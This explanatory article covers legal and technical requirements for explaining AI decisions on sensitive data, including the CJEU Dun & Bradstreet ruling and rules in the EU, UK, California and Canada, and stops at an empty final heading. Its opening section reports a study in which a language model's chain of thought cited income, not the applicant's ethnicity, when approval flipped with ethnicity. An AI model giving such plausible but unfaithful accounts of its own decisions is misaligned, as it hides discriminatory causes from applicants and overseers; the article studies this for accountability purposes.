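# Explainability requirements for AI models trained on sensitive data: what can be required and what can be met

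## What it means for a model to explain itself

An explainability requirement, usually set by a law, a regulator or a court, obliges whoever uses an AI model to be able to give the reasons for its results. Such requirements matter most where a model handles sensitive personal data, as when a lender scores an applicant or a hospital sorts scans. The person affected may want to correct a wrong figure, contest the result or find out whether it relied on something the law forbids. A regulator may want to know how the model behaves across thousands of people. Both need a true account of the model's computation. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, can now write fluent reasons for almost any output, but it is much harder to know whether those reasons describe what the model did.

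### One refused loan, two explanations

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) tested how seven language models decided on synthetic loan applications. In one application, a 55-year-old Caucasian janitor from Dayton, Ohio, with a stated income of $156,564 and a credit score of 567, requested $115,486 to buy a motorcycle. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 rejected it. In its chain of thought, the intermediate text a language model writes before its answer, the model described the income as "exceptionally high for a janitor" and raised the possibility of fraud. When the researchers changed the applicant's ethnicity to African American and kept every financial figure the same, the model described the income as strong and approved the loan.

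The refusal now has two candidate explanations. The income explanation is that the stated salary does not fit the job, a concern any loan officer would recognise. The ethnicity explanation is that the applicant's stated ethnicity led the model to treat that salary as a warning sign instead of a strength.

A single flipped pair is weak evidence for the ethnicity explanation. The models' answers involve some random sampling, and the researchers took one answer per version, so the same application submitted twice might also have produced two different results. The pattern over many pairs is stronger evidence. Across 1,490 pairs, Claude Sonnet 4 approved the minority version six percentage points more often (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 9.3), and the written reasoning cited ethnicity in only 1.7% of the cases where the decision flipped. The ethnicity explanation is therefore accurate as a description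 of the model's general behaviour, but for this one janitor it is a well-founded suspicion. If it is true for him too, the income explanation is convincing but wrong about the model, at least by omission. The salary may well have counted, but the text leaves out why the same salary counted in opposite directions.

Researchers distinguish between an explanation's plausibility, which is how well it convinces a human reader, and its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reports what drove the model's output. The income explanation is very plausible but not very faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, set out the distinction and complained that many researchers blur it. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation to be the model's real reasoning. A plausible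 but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in that courtroom, because an implausible one would at least put the judge on guard. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) goes further and treats the pursuit of plausibility in AI explanations as an ethical problem in itself.

### Sensitive data and its two roles

Sensitive data, in the broad sense, are personal data whose exposure or misuse can seriously harm someone, such as health records, financial details and ethnicity. European law has a narrower term, special category data. Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), *Processing of special categories of personal data*, covers racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, trade union membership, genetic data, biometric data used to identify someone, health, and sex life or sexual orientation. The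 article prohibits processing such data unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent.

Official sources use "sensitive" in both senses. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Special Category Data* describes the listed kinds as "certain types of sensitive personal data", which makes them a subset of sensitive data. The European Commission's public guidance uses "sensitive" only for the listed kinds. The janitor's application includes his ethnicity, which is special category data, and his income and credit score, which are not, though a thief or a hostile employer could do him real damage with them.

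Sensitive data are also used at two stages. Developers train the model on some people's records, and the finished model later takes in the data of the person being judged. The janitor's form is used at the second stage. The training records were gathered months or years earlier and belong mostly to strangers.

Explaining a decision mainly means telling the person being judged which facts about them counted, in which direction, and how much. A patient who wants to know whether a hospital's files went into a commercial product is asking a different question, about what the model learned and from whom, which concerns the training records. A lender could explain exactly how an applicant's income affected their score without knowing whose loan records the model had learned from. The two questions overlap when someone asks why ethnicity affected the model's output at all, since the answer probably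 lies somewhere in its training.

The rules for the two roles can also change separately. In October 2026, White reported in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, wanted to amend the GDPR to let developers train AI models on sensitive data under new safeguards. This was a negotiating position, and the European Parliament had not yet agreed on its own.

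### Why the weights give no readable reasons

A trained model is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, a program runs the formula on past records, compares the output with the known answer, adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. This process produces the final weights, but no list of rules or record of why each weight has the value it does.

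A reader can treat the weights of a very small model as reasons for its decisions. Suppose a lender starts every applicant at 300 points, adds 2 points for each $1,000 of income and subtracts 5 for each percentage point of income spent on debt. An applicant who earns $40,000 and spends 30% of it on debt scores 300 + 80 − 150 = 230. If the cutoff is 250, the calculation shows why she was refused. She lost 150 points for debt, and she would have passed if she had spent 26% of her income on it.

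In a neural network, the kind of model behind today's language systems, a weight no longer corresponds to a fact about the applicant. The first layer mixes all the inputs into hundreds or thousands of intermediate numbers, and dozens of further layers each mix the numbers from the layer before. A small non-linear step at each stage makes the effect of one input depend on the values of the others. A weight deep inside the network therefore multiplies a blend of everything on the form. A reader who knows that this weight equals 0.083 learns nothing about income or debt, and there may be billions of weights like it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, also point to evidence that such models work along many routes at once, of which a single step-by-step narrative can capture at most one.

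A neural network is hard to explain even without secrecy or randomness. An engineer who holds the weights can inspect every multiplication, and with random sampling switched off the computation follows a predetermined path, but the engineer still lacks a way to translate the arithmetic into statements about the applicant. Debevoise's *AI Explainability Explained* (2025), a law firm's guide, contrasts language models with conventional algorithms, which follow a predetermined path whose every branch a reviewer can inspect. That is right about decision trees, but being open to inspection doesn't quite distinguish them from language models.

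The small lender's formula explains both the single refusal and how the lender treats everybody. A network needs separate explanations for the whole model and for one decision. Explaining the whole model means describing how it treats people in general, for example by reporting the six-point gap over 1,490 pairs. A regulator looking for discrimination needs this general pattern and may not care about any particular form. The janitor needs an explanation of what happened in his own case, which an average over other people cannot provide.

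An explanation of either sort can be obtained in two broad ways. An inherently interpretable model is simple enough that its calculation can be read as the explanation, as with the invented lender. A post-hoc explanation is produced after the output exists, either by a separate procedure or by the model itself. Some post-hoc methods, of which Shapley values are the best known, give each input a number for its share in the result. Others produce a counterfactual explanation, which states what change in the person's data would have altered the outcome. Others produce prose. Jacovi and Goldberg describe systems in which developers train an extra component on explanations written by humans so that it learns to produce similar text, but this training does not tie the text to the computation it is supposed to describe.

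Jacovi and Goldberg warn against assuming that post-hoc explanations are unfaithful and inherently interpretable models are faithful, because inherent interpretability is a claim that somebody has to verify. Their example is attention, the part of a language model that sets how much each word draws on the others. Researchers had read attention scores as a built-in explanation until several studies cast doubt on whether the scores reflected what drove the output. Writing an explanation before the decision doesn't guarantee that it is faithful either. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote its remarks about the janitor's salary before the decision, so strictly they were not post-hoc. The choice between an inherently interpretable model and post-hoc explanation falls largely to whoever builds the system. *Task 3* of the guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO),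 recommends considering whether the data and the field call for an inherently interpretable model.

### A working definition of a reasoning path

The phrase "explainable reasoning path" has no settled legal or technical definition. Even the word "explanation" is broad. The ICO's *What goes into an explanation?* uses the Cambridge dictionary's definition, details or reasons that make something clear, and sorts explanations into six types, from the rationale for a result to its impact on society. In 2020, Jacovi and Goldberg found that technical research had no consistent formal definition of faithfulness. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), Mayne, Kang and colleagues still judged the existing frameworks too vague about how to measure it.

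A reasoning path can be defined as an account of the steps from one person's data to one output. It counts as explainable only if it is faithful, understandable to its audience and open to checking. Barez and colleagues offer four conditions for faithfulness, which they wrote for chains of thought but which are general enough to apply to other explanations.

The stated steps must affect the output, a requirement the researchers call causal relevance. If a tester can replace a step with its opposite and get the same answer, the step didn't affect that answer. In the janitor's case, the tester would change "the income appears inconsistent with the occupation" to "the income appears consistent" and check whether the result is still a refusal. Testers check numerical explanations in a similar way, by erasing the inputs an explanation ranks highest and seeing whether the decision changes.

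The output must also depend on the reasoning, and it isn't enough for the steps to have some influence on it. A chain of reasoning can be logical throughout and still be a justification for a conclusion that something else had already determined. Barez and colleagues illustrate this with a geometry problem containing a planted wrong sum, 32 instead of 30. A model may copy the 32 into its last step and its answer without mentioning where the number came from, so the answer appears to come from the working when it actually came from the planted sum.

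The income explanation most clearly fails the completeness condition. An account is complete if it discloses every critical cause of the output. A faithful account can leave out details such as individual multiplications, as long as it keeps the important causes. If a different ethnicity could have turned the refusal into an approval, then ethnicity was a critical cause that the explanation omitted.

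The last condition, soundness, requires the steps to meet the standards of good reasoning, such as logic or legal limits. It is debatable whether soundness belongs in a definition of faithfulness. Barez and colleagues write that it is "not a strict requirement", because a model can itself reason badly, but a few lines later they call all their conditions jointly necessary. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) quotes a definition by the researcher Oana-Maria Camburu that excludes soundness. Under her definition, a faithful explanation accurately describes the model's decision process, and giving correct arguments for the task is a separate matter. Jacovi and Goldberg likewise want explanations to work as well for a model's wrong answers as for its right ones.

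The narrower view is better because a faithful account of bad reasoning is still faithful. If the model counted the janitor's ethnicity against him when refusing him a loan, that would be a terrible reason, but he and his lawyer would need to know it. A definition that excluded unsound reasoning would discard the explanations people most need to contest a decision. Soundness is still worth testing, but as a measure of the model's reasoning rather than of its explanation.

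No explanation fully passes any of these tests. Any explanation shorter than the computation leaves something out, so it will fail to match the computation for some inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg call strictly faithful interpretation a "unicorn" and propose grading faithfulness by degree, since a method may be faithful enough for some tasks or regions of cases and not for others. For a legal requirement, the question then becomes how faithful an explanation must be, and the answer may differ between a list of credit factors and a cancer diagnosis.

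### Who can understand it, and who can check it

A printout of all the weights and every intermediate number computed for the janitor's application would be as faithful as an account can be, but useless to him. A reasoning path must also be understandable to its audience, and different audiences understand different things. An engineer looking for a fault can use a diagram that a judge couldn't follow, and a judge can follow a statistical report that wouldn't help an applicant who wants to know what to fix before applying again.

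The other practical test is whether someone can check the account. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by looking at an explanation, since anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need one, and that they judge plausibility instead. Measuring whether people make better decisions with the explanation does not establish faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights, and their results would improve, although the highlights had nothing to do with how the model worked.

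Checking therefore takes some access to the model. One way in is to change the input and see what happens, as Arcuschin and colleagues did. Mayne and colleagues propose a test that starts from the explanation instead: if it is faithful, it should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. They gave five predictor models a question and another model's answer to it, and asked them to guess that model's answer for a slightly different person, once with its explanation and once without. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

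gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If predictors are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 80% with it, their errors fall from 30% to 20%, a gain of one third. Across 7,000 pairs of cases, on subjects that included heart disease, diabetes and income, the explanations of 18 models produced gains of 11% to 37%. A model's own explanation helped slightly more than one from a different model that had given the same answer, which suggests that a model's explanation of itself carries some information about how it works.

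That is evidence that such explanations are informative, but it is much less reassuring to an individual. Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were what the researchers call highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors guessed wrong after reading them. The researchers caution that an average of this kind may not be enough where safety depends on the worst case. A refused applicant has only one explanation and cannot tell whether it is highly misleading.

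Requirements and explanations vary so much between credit, medicine and data protection law that it helps to ask the same four questions about every case: what was demanded, what was provided, whether it was faithful to the computation, and who could check. Nobody demanded an explanation for the janitor, since he exists only in a test set. The model provided a fluent paragraph about his salary, which probably left out a cause that mattered. The researchers could find that out because they could submit as many altered applications as they liked, whereas a real applicant would have had only the paragraph.

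## The Dun & Bradstreet case: an explanation that contradicted the decision

A mobile phone operator in Austria refused to sign or extend a €10-a-month contract with a customer whom the court papers call CK. The operator had relied on an automated assessment by the credit agency Bisnode Austria, now Dun & Bradstreet Austria (D&B), which rated her as not creditworthy enough. But the information the agency gave CK about her assessment, including a score, suggested that her credit standing was very good.

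Her attempt to get a better answer led to *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22), which the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, decided on 27 February 2025. CK had already won in Austria. The national data protection authority ordered D&B to give her meaningful information about the logic of the assessment, and in October 2019 the Federal Administrative Court found that D&B had neither done so nor properly justified its refusal. D&B had told her that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", which did not explain how it had arrived at her score. The City of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, then decided that D&B had done enough, although D&B had sent CK nothing more. She challenged that decision before the Vienna Administrative Court, which asked the CJEU what the GDPR requires.

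The dispute is about faithfulness. CK received an explanation, and it may have correctly described some calculation, but a calculation that rates a customer as very good can hardly be the one that led an operator to turn her away over €10 a month. The Vienna court saw clear indications that the information was factually incorrect. Either D&B had described a different score from the one behind the refusal, or it had described the right score wrongly. CK was lucky that she could see the problem just by comparing the agency's answer with the refusal, whereas the researchers in the janitor's case needed many paired applications to expose an omission. If D&B had sent her a mediocre score with the same remark about equal weighting, she would have had no reason to doubt the explanation.

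### Why a credit score can count as a decision

Article 22(1) of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Article 22(2) allows exceptions where the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Article 22(3) requires a company that relies on contract or consent to at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) also gives the person the right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The AI Act and the Consumer Credit Directive add further duties.

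On 7 December 2023, the CJEU held that a credit agency makes an automated decision by producing a score if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract (C-634/21). Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, judgment of 7 December 2023, C-634/21, SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* recounts that a consumer whose credit application had failed because of a score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency, wanted to know the logic behind it. The court's ruling rejects the argument that an agency only supplies a number and the company using it decides. Without this rule, CK would be entitled to an explanation only from the phone company, which could not explain the score, and not from the agency that could.

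The CJEU had paused CK's case to wait for the SCHUFA ruling, but the Vienna court did not withdraw its questions afterwards because that ruling did not settle how detailed an explanation has to be. Scholars had disputed whether the GDPR contains a right to an explanation. The phrase "obtain an explanation of the decision" appears only in recital 71, part of the regulation's preamble, and Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued in a 2017 article that no such right exists. The CJEU found a "genuine right to an explanation" of both the mechanism and its result in Article 15(1)(h). It reasoned that people who cannot understand the reasons for a decision cannot effectively contest it, so without an explanation the rights in Article 22(3) would lose much of their purpose.

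### What the expert wanted D&B to disclose

The Vienna court had to tell D&B exactly what to hand over, and it appointed an expert to work that out. The expert's minimum list had four items:

- the personal data about CK that D&B had turned into scoring factors, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula that produced the score
- the value D&B had given CK for each factor
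- the intervals within which different data receive the same value.

The intervals matter because scoring systems often group their inputs. If an agency gives everyone aged 30 to 39 the same value, a 39-year-old customer cannot tell from her value alone that her next birthday will change it.

The expert also wanted a way to check the list, so D&B was to supply other people's scores from the six months before and after CK's, all calculated by the same rule. The court's Advocate General, a legal adviser who proposes an answer before the judges rule, reported that the expert asked for at least 25 comparable cases, with the people's identities left in (Richard de la Tour, 2024, Opinion in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*).

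An invented lender shows why one person's score is not enough. Suppose the lender calculates

score = 2 × income in thousands − 5 × late payments

and accepts anyone who reaches 50. An applicant with an income of 28 and two late payments scores 56 − 10 = 46 and fails. If she asks for the formula, a dishonest lender could tell her that it adds 9 points per late payment to her income in thousands. That gives 28 + 18 = 46, exactly her score, although the formula is absurd and rewards people for paying late. Nothing in her own file exposes the lie. A second applicant, with an income of 40 and no late payments, does expose it, because the true formula gives him 80 and the false one gives him 40. Each further person rules out more false formulas. This is a real test of faithfulness, and it requires no access to the lender's computer, but it does require other people's financial records.

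### What the Court required instead

The CJEU held that D&B must explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to CK's data to obtain the specific result. It did not adopt the expert's list. The word "actually" makes faithfulness a legal requirement. A leaflet on how credit scoring generally works would not meet it, and neither would an accurate account of an equally weighted score that played no part in the refusal.

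The GDPR's general rule on communicating with people about their data also requires the explanation to be concise and intelligible. The judges compared the word "meaningful" across the regulation's language versions, found that some stress usefulness or relevance and others importance, and treated these senses as complementary. They concluded in paragraph 59 that a company cannot meet its duty merely by sending a complex formula or describing every step in detail. Either could be faithful and still be useless to the customer, as a printout of the weights would be in the janitor's case.

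Advocate General Richard de la Tour thought a company could volunteer its algorithm if it also explained it, but need not disclose technical material that only specialists can follow. In his view, it must describe the method, the criteria and their weighting. The expert, by contrast, had said that CK could understand her profile only with the formula and the functions behind its values. The Advocate General is right about what helps a lay reader. His argument is weaker when it comes to checking, because CK could show the formula to someone who understands it, just as the Vienna court had turned to an expert.

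Under paragraph 61, the complexity of the operations does not relieve a company of the duty to explain, and the person must be able to understand which of their data the system used. A lender with a simple scorecard only has to word the explanation clearly, but a lender that uses a neural network may not have a short account of the procedure "actually applied" to give. The CJEU did not say how much a short account may leave out and still describe the procedure actually applied.

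The judges addressed the contradiction in CK's file. If D&B had failed to give her the profile it prepared for the phone operator, she could obtain it through her ordinary right of access to her data. If that profile differed from the favourable result D&B had sent her, D&B would have to explain the difference as part of the logic involved. The judges left it to the Vienna court to establish whether there really were two results.

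### Counterfactual explanations

In paragraph 62, the CJEU gave companies a way to be both brief and accurate. For profiling like D&B's, it said, a national court could find it "sufficiently transparent and intelligible" to tell the person how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. This is a counterfactual explanation, which Wachter, Mittelstadt and the computer scientist Chris Russell had proposed for the GDPR in a 2017 paper, *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*. They wanted to help people understand, contest or act on decisions without making companies reveal how their models work inside.

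The invented lender's applicant scored 46 and needed 50. With an income of 30,000, she would have scored 60 − 10 = 50 and passed. With one late payment instead of two, she would have scored 56 − 5 = 51 and also passed. The lender can therefore truthfully tell her either "you would have been accepted with an income of 30,000" or "you would have been accepted with one late payment instead of two".

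The explanation she hears affects what she can do next. The income version gives her something to aim for, while the late-payment version might prompt her to point out that one of the two payments was not late. A common rule is to report the smallest change that would have altered the result, but there is no neutral way to decide whether 2,000 more in income is a smaller change than one fewer late payment. Someone has to choose a scale for comparing them, usually the company.

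A true counterfactual can also leave out the most important cause. Suppose a second lender uses the same formula but deducts 10 points from anyone who lives in a particular district, and sets its pass mark at 40. The same applicant lives there and scores 56 − 10 − 10 = 36. An income of 30 would have raised her score to exactly 40, and one fewer late payment would have raised it to 41, so this lender can give her the same two explanations as the first. Both are still true, but they leave out the fact that she would have scored 46 and passed if she lived elsewhere. This is plausible, since the expert in CK's case listed address, date of birth and sex as examples of the data behind the scoring factors.

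It is therefore safer to read paragraph 62 together with paragraph 61. If the person must be able to understand which of their data the system used, the second lender should not be able to meet the requirement with a single remark about income. A fuller answer would list every input and show how much a change in each would have altered the result.

Still, counterfactuals have a major advantage over other explanations of complicated models because anyone who can run the model can check them. The checker changes the income to 30, leaves everything else alone and sees whether the answer changes. This works as well for a neural network as for a two-line formula. CK could not run D&B's model, so she would have had to take a counterfactual from the agency on trust too.

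### Trade secrets and other people's records

D&B had argued that a trade secret excused it from saying more. Paragraph 4(6) of Austria's data protection act supported this argument, since it excluded access, as a rule, whenever access would compromise a business or trade secret. The CJEU held that the GDPR does not permit such a blanket rule, because the competing interests have to be weighed case by case and a member state cannot fix the outcome in advance.

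Under the procedure that has replaced the rule, a company that believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's personal data must give the material to the data protection authority or the court. That body weighs the interests and decides whether the person may see everything, a part or possibly very little. The company cannot use secrecy to refuse all information. Richard de la Tour expected such conflicts to be uncommon because he thought companies did not have to disclose their algorithms.

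The expert's 25 comparison cases are the obvious candidate for this route. Giving CK the named credit files of 25 strangers would harm them to help her, and Richard de la Tour described creditworthiness data as sensitive information about a person's private life. He suggested that anonymised examples could help CK understand her own result. A judge or regulator could look at the full records instead but, as the Vienna court had already recognised, CK would then depend on somebody else to find the error in an explanation that only she had a strong motive to question.

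### Who checks that the explanation is the real one?

The Vienna court had asked whether the information must be extensive enough for the person to determine if the decision was really based on it. It feared that otherwise a company could send incorrect information and the right of access would be useless.

Richard de la Tour answered yes. He proposed that the person must be able to verify an "objectively verifiable consistency and causal link" between the method and criteria used and the result. This is close to the causal relevance condition in research on faithfulness. But he also thought companies could keep their algorithms secret. It is hard to see how CK could verify a causal link from a plain-language description alone.

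The CJEU did not repeat his test. It answered the Vienna court's question and two others together, relying on the duty to explain the procedure actually applied. It said that people can use the general right of access to check whether their personal data are correct. That would help CK if D&B had her date of birth wrong, but not if D&B had every fact right and misdescribed what it did with them.

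The trade-secret procedure fills some of this gap, because an authority that holds the formula can recalculate the score. The Vienna court had asked whether the authority or court should independently verify the company's account. In their answer, the judges mentioned only the balancing of interests, so an authority could decide how much CK may see without testing whether that account is true. It could run that test, because the GDPR allows it to demand all the information it needs for its work. The person concerned therefore has a right to a faithful explanation but no sure way to tell whether the explanation they receive is faithful.

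### What Austrian authorities and courts did next

Within two weeks, on 11 March 2025, the Austrian data protection authority (Datenschutzbehörde, 2025) wrote to the trade body for credit agencies that it would now apply a high standard to explanations. A general description of scoring would probably not be enough, and the explanation had to address the individual's own case. Agencies that claimed trade secrecy would have to disclose the secret to the authority. The authority also reminded the agencies that it could impose fines.

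On 28 May 2025 the Federal Administrative Court (Bundesverwaltungsgericht) decided a separate complaint that is easy to confuse with CK's. According to the trade publication PPC Land, the agency had told companies in 2016 and 2018 that the complainant had a score of 2.02, meaning "very good creditworthiness", after earlier claiming that it held no specific score for him or her. The figures came out only in court. The agency's claim of trade secrecy failed because it never submitted the supposedly secret material, despite repeated requests. An order on the same proceedings (Bundesverwaltungsgericht, 2024) shows that they arose because the data protection authority failed to decide in time, whereas in CK's case the authority had decided in her favour. The parties' names are blacked out in the published order, so it does not show whether the agency was D&B.

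The most detailed application so far is a case the Datenschutzbehörde decided on 25 September 2025, involving another agency, KSV1870, and a client of the privacy organisation noyb. The client had applied to an energy supplier, Unsere Wasserkraft, and received a welcome message and a refusal within the same minute. According to the client, KSV1870 had given him a risk score of 403, and a letter from the supplier suggested that it automatically refused anyone scoring 400 or above. PPC Land's *Austrian authority rules credit scoring fully automated decisions unlawful* reports that his score corresponded to a 3.53% probability of default within twelve months.

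In its explanation, KSV1870 listed the variables that could enter the score and said that each could have a positive, negative or neutral effect. The Datenschutzbehörde called this trivial, since no other kind of effect is conceivable. KSV1870 had also said that payment problems count against a person and property counts in their favour. The authority observed that everyone already knows this. After the CJEU's judgment, the authority asked KSV1870 whether it wanted to add anything, and KSV1870 replied that it had already described the logic precisely and plausibly.

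In the authority's view, the client still could not tell how far different data would have changed the result, which is the test from paragraph 62. A useful answer would only have needed to tell him that he had missed the apparent cutoff by four points and which entries could have moved his score below it. After he complained, the agency rechecked his score by hand and lowered it, but he had already signed a more expensive contract elsewhere.

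The authority gave both companies four weeks to provide a proper explanation. The explanation had to state which personal data and which mathematical and statistical principles produced the score, how each input influenced the result, and what the score could mean for a contract, in terms an average person could understand. This order is closer to the expert's list in CK's case than the CJEU's wording is, but it does not require comparison cases or any other means of checking the explanation.

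The supplier received 6,000 to 10,000 applications a month. The authority estimated that checking even the lower number by hand would take about 18 full-time employees, so it accepted that automation was necessary for the supplier's contracts. But KSV1870 had no contract with the man and no consent from him, so the authority barred it from calculating scores about him for automated decisions unless he agreed.

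German authorities and courts have taken a similar position. LG Bayreuth (2025), a regional court, held in April 2025 that an agency must explain which inputs affect a score, in what way and with what weight, and that trade secrecy did not exempt it from doing so. That September, Hamburg's data protection authority fined a financial company €492,000 for giving boilerplate answers to people whose card applications it had automatically refused, the blog datenschutz notizen reports.

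Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), has since narrowed who is entitled to an explanation. On 11 June 2026 it ruled on a man's complaint against a credit agency. A mail-order company had looked up his score in April 2019. The lower court had ordered an explanation because it considered such scores a decisive factor in whether a shop lets a customer pay by invoice or instalments. The higher court set that ruling aside because nobody had established that the mail-order company had made any particular decision about him based on the score. It had already held in December 2025 that the mere possibility of harm is not enough.

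CK would pass this test easily, because her operator told her that it had refused her and why. A shopper who doesn't see "pay by invoice" among the options may never learn that a score was involved, and now has to establish that before anyone owes them an explanation of its logic. On the same day, according to PPC Land's *Statistical credit score inputs fall outside GDPR, Austrian court rules*, the court held in a separate case that the general statistical parameters an agency feeds into its scoring are not in themselves personal data. A person therefore cannot demand them under the ordinary right of access, although they would need them to recalculate their own score.

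## Other rules: who must explain what, and to whom

CK could demand an explanation under the GDPR because an automated score had in effect decided her case. If a clerk at the phone company had weighed the score against other information before turning her away, the company could have argued that Article 22 did not apply. The table compares five newer rules, which apply under different conditions. Under the EU's AI Act, a provider develops an AI system and a deployer uses it, so a bank that buys a scoring model is a deployer. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, including credit scoring and recruitment.

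| Rule | Trigger | Recipient | Content | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | A deployer's decision based on the output of an Annex III system (except critical infrastructure), with legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights | The affected person | The system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision | 2 August 2026 |
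| EU Consumer Credit Directive (2023/2225), Article 18(8) | A creditworthiness assessment that involves automated processing of personal data | A consumer who asks the lender | The logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision, plus a chance to respond and to have the lender review the result | 20 November 2026 |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | A significant decision without meaningful human involvement | The affected person | Information about the decision, plus a chance to respond, contest it and obtain human intervention | 5 February 2026 |
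| California's automated-decision regulations | Technology that replaces or substantially replaces human judgment in decisions on lending, housing, education, work or healthcare | The consumer, by notice beforehand and on request afterwards | The purpose, the logic as applied to the consumer's own data, and the outcome | 1 January 2027 |
| Canada's Guideline E-23 | Use of models by federally regulated banks, insurers and other financial institutions | The institution's own risk managers and its supervisor | Documentation, validation and monitoring in proportion to the model's risk | 1 May 2027 |

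### When Article 86 began to apply

Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* entitles people to "clear and meaningful explanations" from the deployer. It still applies from 2 August 2026, although the EU postponed much of the Act in July 2026 through an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI. The adopted text (Council of the EU, 2026) keeps 2 August 2026 as the general starting date and does not amend Article 86, which is in Chapter IX. For high-risk systems, it delays Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III until 2 December 2027 for those in Annex III and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It also gives providers of existing generative systems until 2 December 2026 to meet a duty to mark AI-generated content.

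Section 1 contains the rules for classifying a system as high-risk, and Sections 2 and 3 contain the duties to document it, keep records and help deployers interpret its output. Someone refused a loan therefore has a right to an explanation of a high-risk system sixteen months before the classification rules take effect. Her bank could argue that no system is legally high-risk until then. She could answer that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, and that a right should have effect from its starting date. Her reading seems better, but an exemption for older systems may block her claim.

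Under that exemption, a type of system already on the market before the relevant date can stay in use without new obligations until its design changes significantly. Article 86 also applies only where no other EU law provides the same right. A borrower will therefore usually be better off relying on the GDPR or the Consumer Credit Directive, which member states had to turn into national law.

The amending regulation justifies the delay by citing late technical standards, missing national authorities and the cost of complying without them. In July 2025, more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and ASML, had asked for a two-year pause because they considered the rules unclear and overlapping. In November 2025, over 100 civil society groups and trade unions objected that the Commission's wider package would roll back digital rights. *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), from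 the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, concludes that the amendments left the Act's core obligations intact. That is a fair description of Article 86 as written, but a bank will struggle to explain a purchased system well if its supplier does not yet have to document it.

### How much human involvement removes the duty

Suppose a bank employee sees a score of 46 against a cutoff of 50 and confirms the refusal after ten seconds. The Consumer Credit Directive still entitles the applicant to an explanation, because the assessment involved automated processing. Article 86 also covers her, since the decision was based on the system's output. In the UK, her rights under Article 22C depend on whether a ten-second review counts as meaningful human involvement.

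California's regulations define human involvement more precisely. The reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision. A ten-second review would probably fail that test. The state's privacy act exempts personal information covered by federal financial privacy law, so many bank loan files fall outside these rules. US credit law has its own notice requirements for refused applicants.

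Earlier drafts of California's rules also covered technology that substantially facilitates a human decision. Business groups objected that this would catch ordinary software, and the state's privacy agency narrowed the definition. Consumer, privacy and labour groups then objected that companies could avoid the rules by putting a person at the end of the process. Their objection is stronger with regard to explanations, because an employee who relies on a score of 46 can say that it was too low but can't say why it was 46.

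### Explanations for a person and evidence for a supervisor

Guideline E-23 does not entitle a refused customer to an explanation. It comes from the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, which supervises Canada's federal banks and insurers and wants them to control the risks of their models. Evidence about those risks usually concerns the whole model, like the six-point approval gap in the janitor's test, rather than any one applicant.

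The AI Act imposes both kinds of duty. Providers must prepare technical documentation for authorities and instructions for deployers, and deployers must explain individual decisions to the people affected. The Omnibus also strengthened the AI Office, the European Commission's supervisory body for AI. The Office's authority mainly covers systems whose provider also built the underlying general-purpose model and systems within very large online platforms. It can order a company to give it access to a system under its authority and to explain that system. Its officials can inspect premises, question staff and bring in outside experts. A company that supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information can be fined.

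A supervisor with these powers can compare the explanation with the system, which CK could not do. But CK had noticed the contradiction, and a supervisor is unlikely to read every refusal letter. People can alert supervisors to such problems by complaining, and the Council of the EU text lets the AI Office use its powers after a complaint from the public. California gives trade secrets more protection than the EU does. A business answering a consumer's request need not reveal them, and the regulations do not send the withheld material to a judge or regulator to balance the competing interests, a step the CJEU requires.

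### Explaining a decision and justifying it

Górski (2026) distinguishes a legal duty to explain from a legal duty to justify. For example, the invented lender that deducted 10 points for living in a particular district could faithfully explain a refusal by saying "You lost 10 points because of your address", but that would not justify the refusal. If the district stands in for ethnicity, the deduction may be unlawful discrimination, and the explanation lets the applicant argue that it is.

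The lender could also justify the refusal without explaining it. It might write that the applicant's income barely covers the repayments, which would be a lawful reason to refuse almost anyone in her position. If the deduction for her address actually tipped the result, the letter gives a reason that could have justified the refusal but didn't cause it. A court that checks only whether the stated reason is lawful would miss this.

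Most of the rules in the table require explanations and leave justification to other law, such as discrimination or consumer law. The rights to contest a result and to have a person review it connect explanation and justification, because a reviewer needs the faithful account before deciding whether the result should stand.

### Whether sensitive data calls for a stricter explanation

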